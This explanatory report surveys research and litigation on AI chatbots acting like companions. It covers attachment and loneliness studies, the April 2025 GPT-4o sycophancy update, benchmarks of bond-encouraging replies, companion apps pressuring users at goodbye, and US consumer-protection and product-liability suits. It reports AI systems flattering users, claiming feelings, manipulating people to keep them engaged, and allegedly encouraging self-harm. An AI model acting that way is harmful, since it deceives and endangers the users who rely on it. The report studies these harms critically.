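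A larger study from August 2026 gives a reason to be careful with forum evidence. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used several language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. The search terms favored posts about relationships and attachment, yet only 45 percent concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot. Treating every post in such forums as a sign of attachment would therefore more than double the count. Fabes agrees with the earlier study that the bonds matter to people who have them. Two-thirds of the posts about a writer's own bot contained emotional language, compared with 15 percent of posts about bots in general.

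### Does a chatbot make people lonelier?

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and spending evenings with a chatbot may make people lonely. Researchers can distinguish these effects with a trial that randomly assigns the factor they want to study, but not with a survey taken at one moment.

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the best-known trial. They asked 981 people, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Most had never used a companion chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or whatever the participant liked).

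People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier. They also socialized less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and used it more compulsively, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores. This is the trial's most quoted result, but randomization does not support it, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the move.

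The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes the same project's survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. In this survey too, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, and their conversations sometimes included pet names. The survey supports the pattern but has the same weakness.

Across the whole trial, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. No group went without a chatbot for the month, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

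The assigned topics are better evidence, because the participants did not choose them. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. At the start and end of the same trial, participants also said whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal matters (Shi et al., 2026). After a month of personal conversations, preference for humans had fallen by 10.3 percent and preference for AI had risen by 11.6 percent. Among people free to choose their topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4 percent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 percent. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed non-personal topics. They also used ChatGPT every day, so they serve as a comparison group for this question.

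Shi and colleagues argue from this that ordinary use of an assistant, with "no special emotional design," is enough to redirect people from friends to AI. The trial supports a weaker claim. One of its three versions of ChatGPT had instructions to be more emotionally engaging, and the people whose preferences shifted most had been told to discuss something personal every day. The group that chose its own topics is closer to ordinary use, and its preferences also shifted, but less. The trial also recorded only what participants said they preferred, not whether they called their friends less often.

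Among heavy users in the trial, those assigned non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, became more dependent than those assigned personal ones. One would expect the opposite if personal conversation draws people toward AI. Preferring a chatbot as a listener and being unable to do without it may be separate conditions that can come from different kinds of use.

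*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, supports that reading. It compared people who considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots with people who did not, and the groups differed most clearly in reliance. The dependent group also thought better of AI in general. But the study found emotional effects in general-purpose use as well, and one of the questionnaires it examined includes an item on feeling "uneasy, anxious, or upset" without access to a chatbot. A student could feel that way about an assistant she uses only for essays and has never thought of as a friend, and a rule against chatbots engaging in romantic talk or claiming to have feelings would not help her.

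## Do assistants act like companions without being designed to?

General-purpose assistants sometimes act like companions without being designed to, mostly when a user starts treating them as companions. How readily they do this varies widely between companies, and even between releases from the same company.

### How a model built for tasks becomes personal

Language models learn from text that includes people comforting each other by saying they understand and describing what worked for them, so a model may do the same, although it has no life experience to draw on. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who gets anxious at parties and asks how the assistant copes. The assistant recommends deep breaths, then adds that it sometimes steps outside for a few minutes.

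Companies then tune the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes answers and the company scores them using a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One signal can be whether users liked the answer. If people tend to prefer the kinder of two answers, the model becomes kinder without anyone deciding that it should be a friend.

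Long conversations strengthen assistants' tendency to act like companions. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier warm replies. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked 14 human-like behaviors over five replies. For nine of them, at least half of the cases first appeared after the opening reply. When one reply contained such a behavior, the next was also more likely to contain one.

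Users steer the conversation too, often without meaning to. Suppose a student thanks Inkwell, the invented homework assistant, for always being there. If Inkwell answers that it is glad to be, she may ask the next day whether it missed her. Each friendly answer makes a slightly more personal question seem natural, and Inkwell may end up agreeing to things it would have declined at the start. Memory lets this pattern continue from one day to the next, and a voice adds tone, pauses and laughter. The benchmarks described below all used text, so they don't measure the effect of a voice.

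### Why user approval favors warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how warmth affects people by changing only the model. They took the openly available model Llama-3.1-70B and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, simulating emotion or claiming life experience. They added or subtracted that pattern to make five versions, from very cold to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which the participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

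In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and across the month participants found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful. A company that asks users to rate single replies is therefore measuring the appeal of warmth when it is greatest, and training on those ratings will overvalue warmth.

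Meanwhile, the warm versions increased attachment. They made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and shifted their view of the model 14 points from "tool" toward "friend," but had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the model more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the estimate was one in 11.

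Most of these effects peaked at a moderate setting, because the warmest version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the setting with the strongest effect. This rise is what one would expect if approval ratings had caused it, but it doesn't prove that they did.

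Memory had less effect than many legislators assume. Giving the model access to earlier chats made people see it as slightly more of a friend and slightly more conscious, but most other measures did not change. People found the warm versions more personalized even without that access.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it had put into ChatGPT in May 2024. The update made the model much more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions," in OpenAI's words. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

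The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company gave no results isolating the effect of any one change.

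OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem for different reasons:

- **Automated tests** covered subjects such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- **A trial with a small number of users** showed that they liked the new version. Since user approval had probably helped cause the problem, more approval was a poor way to detect it.
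- **Expert testers** tried the model by hand, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the trial had responded well.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it." OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behavior already discouraged sycophancy.

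OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to consider blocking releases over personality problems. It also acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice," which it had seen less of a year before.

The people who later campaigned to keep GPT-4o missed a version that OpenAI had considered acceptable, not the April update, which lasted only a few days. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement in January, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Most users don't pay, and if they could not choose GPT-4o, that figure understates its appeal.

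OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and a petition to restore it soon had almost 21,000 signatures (TechRadar, *'I'm grieving'*, 2026). Before the removal, some users tried to build their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

Not all of the protest was about lost companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal bond in 27 percent. It found reliance on the model for work or other practical tasks in 13 percent. Some posts showed both, and about two-thirds showed neither. Many people objected that OpenAI had taken away a choice they were paying for.

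### Accident and choice

OpenAI deliberately gave its later models some of their warmth, though it did not intend the sycophancy of April 2025. The company says feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also lets users pick a "Friendly" style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

This difference could matter under New York's Article 47 and Oregon's law, where coverage depends partly on design. If a behavior appeared by accident and the operator removed it within days, the operator can argue that it never designed that behavior. Offering a friendly tone is clearly a design decision, but a friendly tone alone is not a simulated relationship. Under California's SB 243, the operator's reasons matter much less.

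Some companion-like behavior is only partly designed. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that fine-tuning five models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer answers also made them more sycophantic and led them to make more errors. A company that chooses a warm tone might therefore make its assistant flatter users without intending to.

### What tests of assistants found

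*INTIMA*, a benchmark of companionship behavior (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), uses 368 messages based on Reddit users' accounts of emotional bonds with AI. In one, the user tells the assistant that only it truly understands them. Four general-purpose models answered each message once, and another model rated the answers. All four encouraged companionship more often than they set limits. Google's Gemma-3 encouraged it most often and Microsoft's Phi-4 least often. Placing AI above human company was the rarest kind of encouragement.

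Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely of the four models to resist being treated as a person when users wrote about love or friendship, but it and Gemma-3 set the fewest limits when users described loneliness or distress. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that these behaviors come from the tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. That is plausible, but they did not test untuned models for comparison. Their scoring is also strict, since a follow-up question that goes beyond what the user needed can count as an attempt to retain the user.

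Ibrahim and colleagues used longer exchanges, with a simulated user who was not trying to provoke anything. They ran 960 conversations with each of four assistants from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four validated the user's feelings in more than half of their messages. Human-like behavior was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The researchers also had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini instructed to be either more or less human-like. People rated the more human-like version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the less human-like version 3.25, so the behaviors the study measured do affect how people see a chatbot.

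*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), one of two 2026 tests of newer models, had an AI play four adults, including a recently widowed retiree named Ray. Each simulated user started with an ordinary request, then, over up to 12 exchanges, treated the assistant as human, expressed affection for it, relied on it for decisions, or did all three. The 800 conversations, held with eight assistants, also included ordinary ones for comparison. Gemini 3 Flash told Ray, "You aren't just a session of data to me; you are Ray."

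When the simulated user applied all three kinds of pressure, every assistant except the two Claude models, six of the eight, encouraged the bond significantly more than in the ordinary conversations. A second AI judge ranked the assistants in almost the same order but found a significant increase in only four. It also put the highest average score at 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 7.1 times under the first judge, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the differences. Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that a company's training choices matter a lot.

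*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT, some of them rewritten. Each message had led older models to break at least one of nine rules, such as those against expressing emotions, flattering the user, or failing to tell someone who treats the model as a person that it is an AI. Because the study selected difficult messages, its results show how models compare but not how often they break the rules in everyday use.

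| Company | Encouragement of a bond, from 0 to 3 (Singh and colleagues) | Share of rule checks failed (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.14; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.26 | Claude Opus 5.5: 28.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano: 0.39; GPT-5: 0.40 | GPT-6 Astra: 19.2% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.80; Gemini 3 Flash: 0.82 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: about 34% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 0.82; older Grok Fast: 0.99 | Grok 4.7: 13.8% |

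xAI comes last in one test and first in the other. Part of the reason is that Huang and colleagues tested newer models. They found that Grok's failure rate fell from 67.3 percent to 13.8 percent in 19 months, so a company's reputation can be out of date after a single release. The tests also measure different things. An assistant could flatter users freely and still refuse to play a lonely man's best friend.

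The most capable models did not do best, and giving a Claude model more time to reason made no difference. Even Grok 4.7 failed 53 percent of the checks on whether it disclosed that it was an AI. The two lowest-scoring models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, failed more checks in longer conversations.

Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four models with the same prompts through their chat apps and through the developer interface, and found that sycophancy differed between the two. A test through the developer interface may therefore not exactly match what a teenager sees in the app.

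### What happens when the user says goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and the researchers judged whether the app's reply used emotional pressure to keep the conversation going. They collected 200 replies from each app.

| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional pressure |
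|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline average of 37 percent excludes Flourish, a wellness app. Including it lowers the average to 31 percent. In some replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it claimed to need the user or described grabbing the user's arm.

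Such replies prolonged conversations in a follow-up experiment with 1,161 adults. People who received a normal goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages, while those whose chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing sent 3.6. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of companion apps similarly described feeling pressure to reassure their companions and return to them.

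De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general-purpose assistants, so their audit can't show whether ChatGPT or Claude would do the same. The closest evidence comes from two benchmarks. Huang and colleagues test a rule against "engagement hooks," tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. Models broke this rule, but it was not among the three they broke most often. Kaffee and colleagues found many replies that invited the user to keep talking. This suggests that assistants prolong conversations mainly with offers and questions, and seldom with guilt. But neither benchmark focused on what an assistant says when someone tries to leave, so the question is still open.

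### How much the label predicts

Whether a chatbot is labeled an assistant or a companion is a poor guide to what it will say. The companion app Flourish did not pressure departing users to stay, while PolyBuzz pressured them more than half the time. Assistants also differ widely from one another, and some readily accept the role of a close friend. *CompanionBench* (2026) found that leading models fall short as companions mostly in the substance of their support, and less in warmth. None of these studies used the same test on assistants and companion apps, so they don't show how much more the average companion app acts like a companion than the average assistant does.

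The label is a better guide to what a company builds around the model. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five companion apps, found manipulative interface designs, game-like rewards and erotic content. The apps also give each character a background story and offer features such as synthetic voices and video calls. Users seem to respond to these additions as well as to the model. In research reviewed by *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. This difference may arise simply because people who want a close bond are more likely to choose Replika.

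An inspector can find most of these features by looking through the app, but has to hold long conversations with the assistant to learn how it answers a lonely user.

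## What can consumer-protection and liability law do without a companion category?

Laws against deceiving customers or selling them dangerous products apply to every chatbot, whether the company sells a simulated girlfriend or a homework helper. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, advises operators of both companion and non-companion chatbots to make sure that their products work as described and don't mislead people about their abilities. A case under these older laws doesn't require a definition of a companion, but someone has to prove deception, carelessness or a dangerous design, and usually an injury as well.

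### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can enforce it. Most states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce and which often let consumers sue too.

A company's representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably under the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what people do about the product. The FTC does not have to show that any particular consumer was misled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes.

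A practice can be unfair without creating a false impression. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Suppose a lonely 15-year-old tells Inkwell, the invented homework assistant, that nobody at school talks to her. It replies, "I care about you, and I'll always be here."

| Element | The FTC's argument | The company's best answer |
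|---|---|---|
| Deception: a representation or practice | The company trained Inkwell to talk this way | A model generated the sentence, and no employee approved it |
| Deception: likely to mislead | A lonely teenager may believe it | The screen tells her that Inkwell is AI |
| Deception: material | Feeling cared for keeps her using the app | She uses it for essays |
| Unfairness: substantial injury | She may withdraw from people and get worse | Nothing shows that this sentence harmed her |
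| Unfairness: not reasonably avoidable | She can't avoid a harm that she doesn't see coming | She can close the app |
| Unfairness: not outweighed by benefits | Inkwell could comfort her without claiming to care | The warmth helped her on a bad night |

The main difficulty with a deception claim is showing that the teenager was likely to be misled. The FTC considers how a practice affects an ordinary member of the group it targets, so a teenager's understanding counts if the company aims Inkwell at teenagers. But she might take "I care about you" the way she takes the verse in a greeting card. Proof that she became attached wouldn't show that she was misled, because people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine. The FTC would need evidence of what teenagers believe when they read such a sentence.

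Substantial injury is the hardest of the six elements to prove. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily be enough. Self-harm would qualify, but the agency would have to connect it to the way Inkwell talks. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions of a model increased attachment without a measurable effect on emotional or social health. Its participants were adults, and teenagers may react differently. A small injury to many people can also count as substantial, which would help in a case against a popular assistant, but someone would still have to measure the injury.

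The FTC would therefore probably rely on deception, which doesn't require an injury. It would have a much easier case if Inkwell's maker had advertised the app to parents as safe for teenagers when the company's own tests showed otherwise. The agency could quote the advertisement, and the case wouldn't depend on what it means for software to care.

### The FTC's record

The FTC's AI cases have mostly been about advertising. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes two of them. DoNotPay promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one, and Workado exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI writing. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service. None of these cases depended on a chatbot's emotional manner.

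The agency came closest to that subject in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders went to OpenAI and Google's parent company as well as the maker of Character.AI. According to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025), the agency wanted to know how companies evaluate the safety of their chatbots "when acting as companions." This wording refers to what a chatbot does, so it includes an assistant that someone treats as a friend.

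Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, listed some of the information that the FTC sought:

- which age groups use the chatbots, and for how long;
- which characters are most popular with each age group;
- how often conversations with minors turn sexual;
- whether companies restrict use by age or offer parental controls;
- how they test for harm and try to reduce it.

The agency also asked how the companies make money from engagement. The answers could supply some of the evidence of injury that an unfairness case lacks, because the companies hold records that outside researchers rarely see. The commissioners approved the orders 3 to 0 but set no deadline for finishing the study. In October 2025, California's US senators, Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff, urged the FTC to examine whether chatbot companies could detect and respond to mental health crises. As of early December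 2026, the agency does not appear to have published a report on the study or brought a case based on it.

### What the states have alleged

State attorneys general have been more active. In December 2025, 42 of them sent AI companies a letter warning that "sycophantic and delusional" answers could violate consumer-protection and children's privacy laws (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026, *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*). The letter has no legal force of its own, but it makes it harder for a company to argue later that it didn't know regulators objected to sycophancy.

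Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that it had failed to protect minors. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, before the case produced a judgment. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt, which it blamed on high development costs.

In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer would normally not inherit the seller's liabilities on those terms, so people with claims would have to seek payment from the proceeds. Disney made the opening bid for some of the assets. The court scheduled an auction for December 1 and a sale hearing for December 3 and 4.

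Two days after the Character.AI bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states had investigated the company and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and the states worried that a buyer could lift those restrictions. A statute avoids that problem because it binds whoever operates the chatbot next.

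Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, accusing the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. In late September, the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

If Florida obtained that order, teenagers in the state would lose far more than under California's Adam's Law or New York's S9051B, which both let operators offer minors a restricted assistant. Florida is directly seeking the kind of ban that Governor Newsom feared when he vetoed AB 1064, and its legislature would not have to vote on it. The state still has to persuade a judge that OpenAI broke the law and that a narrower order wouldn't be enough. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise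 Institute think tank, Calvert (2026) expects that even if the suit fails, it will give other plaintiffs a model to follow and legislators a list of targets.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products, including to parents. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company claimed for its app. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

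In their complaints, the states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. This supports their claim that the safety promises were false, without their having to prove that kind language is itself unlawful. The complaints also cover dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes, which companion laws largely don't address.

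Of the eight states, only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed companion laws by September, so general consumer law is the main tool the other five have.

The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). The states' claims are still unproven. Counting Florida's suit, courts in nine states will now consider many of the same allegations, and they may reach different conclusions.

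### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Private suits over chatbots mostly rest on product liability and negligence. Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful. Negligence requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the defect or carelessness caused the injury.

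Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and a violation of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices.

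The companies asked the federal court to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the suit continue. She also declined, for the time being, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech.

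The ruling mattered to other plaintiffs because strict liability traditionally covers products, not services, and software does not fit neatly into either category. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas and expressions in the conversations.

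That distinction would complicate a suit over Inkwell's "I care about you," because the sentence is expression. A plaintiff would do better to challenge the system that produced it, for instance by showing that the company rewarded the model for making students come back and had no safeguard for a student who stopped seeing her friends.

Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Character.AI was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. The families avoided a trial they might have lost, but settlements set no precedent, so other chatbot makers learned little about what the law requires of them.

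### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the fall of 2024, according to the complaint his parents filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that he confided in it and grew psychologically dependent on it, and that it encouraged his suicide and gave him explicit instructions. He was 16 when he died in April 2025. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

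His parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI failed to warn users and was negligent. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their strict-liability theory is that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This standard may favor plaintiffs in cases about assistants, because a parent who would be wary of a romance app has less reason to expect danger from something a teenager uses for homework.

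OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It has pointed to his earlier mental health problems and a new medication, and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Causation is likely to be hard to prove in any such case, because many suicides have several causes and the person who could best explain what the conversations meant has died.

In February 2026, a judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The lawyers' motion described eight of the cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, reproduced their breakdown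 in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight involved deaths, at ages from 16 to 48, and only two involved minors. Most of the protections in companion laws would not have applied to the six adults, even if the laws had been in force and had covered ChatGPT.

Four of the eight also used negligence per se, which treats the violation of a safety law as proof of carelessness. If a court decides that a chatbot statute such as California's SB 243 covers an assistant, the lack of a crisis protocol might help a family prove negligence, whatever damages the statute itself provides.

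Early in 2026, Mondaq, which publishes law firm commentary, reported that the *Raine* court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a legal duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it had caused his death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced new suits that it expected to join the group of cases.

One lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. On that account, the danger came from the ideas rather than from any pretense of friendship. A ban on claiming emotions would not have addressed that danger, though a ban on encouraging suicide might have. Negligence law has no list of prohibited outputs, so it can address harms that legislators didn't anticipate.

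Federal courts are also hearing suits over ChatGPT. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss one brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The estate alleges that conversations with ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that a second suit over the same deaths was already under way in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was at fault. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense would be weaker if a company's own systems had flagged the conversations.

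SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. Because the verdict rests on negligence, it doesn't settle whether software counts as a product. A chatbot plaintiff could still cite it as evidence that juries will hold a company responsible for a design that keeps young people engaged.

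### Is it deceptive to steer a chatbot?

The FTC has also proposed a reading of Section 5 that could complicate the states' efforts. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued on July 1, says that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the reasoning is that AI companies have marketed their products, explicitly or by implication, as giving the best and most reliable answers they can. That marketing becomes misleading if a company secretly pursues some other goal.

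The proposal follows from a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter a model's truthful outputs. The proposal's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which is separate from the state's chatbot law. The FTC (2026) said the act appears to coerce companies into advancing the state's "ideological objectives." Under the proposal, complying with a state law does not excuse deceptive steering, though truthfully disclosing the model's aims may prevent the deception.

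Companion laws also require operators to change what their chatbots say, so the two could collide. Whether they do depends on the duty:

- **Claimed feelings:** California's and New York's rules against claiming human emotions probably cause no conflict, since a chatbot that stops saying "I was thinking about you last night" becomes more accurate.
- **Flattery:** New York's ban on flattering minors likewise moves answers toward what a student should expect when she asks whether her essay is good.
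- **Crisis referrals:** A user who asks a factual question about an overdose may get a hotline number instead of an answer. The operator has put safety ahead of a complete answer, which could count as steering if it never told users that it does this.

An operator could resolve the third conflict with a plain notice that the assistant may withhold information to protect people. If the FTC accepts such notices, the risk to companion laws is smaller than the proposal's broad wording suggests.

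The same reasoning could also support a case against sycophancy. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, including those who wanted an honest opinion. But the FTC's announcement focuses on ideology and gives no sign that the agency would use the theory this way.

In Techdirt, Keith Fentonmiller points out that the proposal doesn't identify a single deceived consumer, and argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. He also doubts that disclosure would work for Truthly, a chatbot that advertises a Catholic outlook but also promises "the truth." He recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency's chairman thought judging news content was not a government agency's job.

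ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. This objection is especially persuasive for personal conversations. Unlike a question about the date of the Dust Bowl, a girl's remark that nobody talks to her has no single accurate reply, so it is hard to say what would count as steering away from an accurate one.

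The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw its proposed policy statement. The comment period closed on July 31. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, and courts could disagree.

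### Waiting for a case

Despite these difficulties, general law covers products that companion laws don't. An assistant in the side panel of an email program may be exempt from Colorado's chatbot law, but the company that offers it still can't lie about its safety. Consumer and negligence law also protect adults, whom most of the stricter chatbot rules leave out.

But the protection usually comes late. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and new cases were still joining the litigation over his death 18 months later. By then OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, the model he used, from ChatGPT, so an order to fix it would no longer protect many people. A judgment could still compensate his family and make other companies more careful. An attorney general can seek an order before anyone else is hurt, as Florida's has, but the state still needs evidence, and so far much of it has come from people who were harmed.

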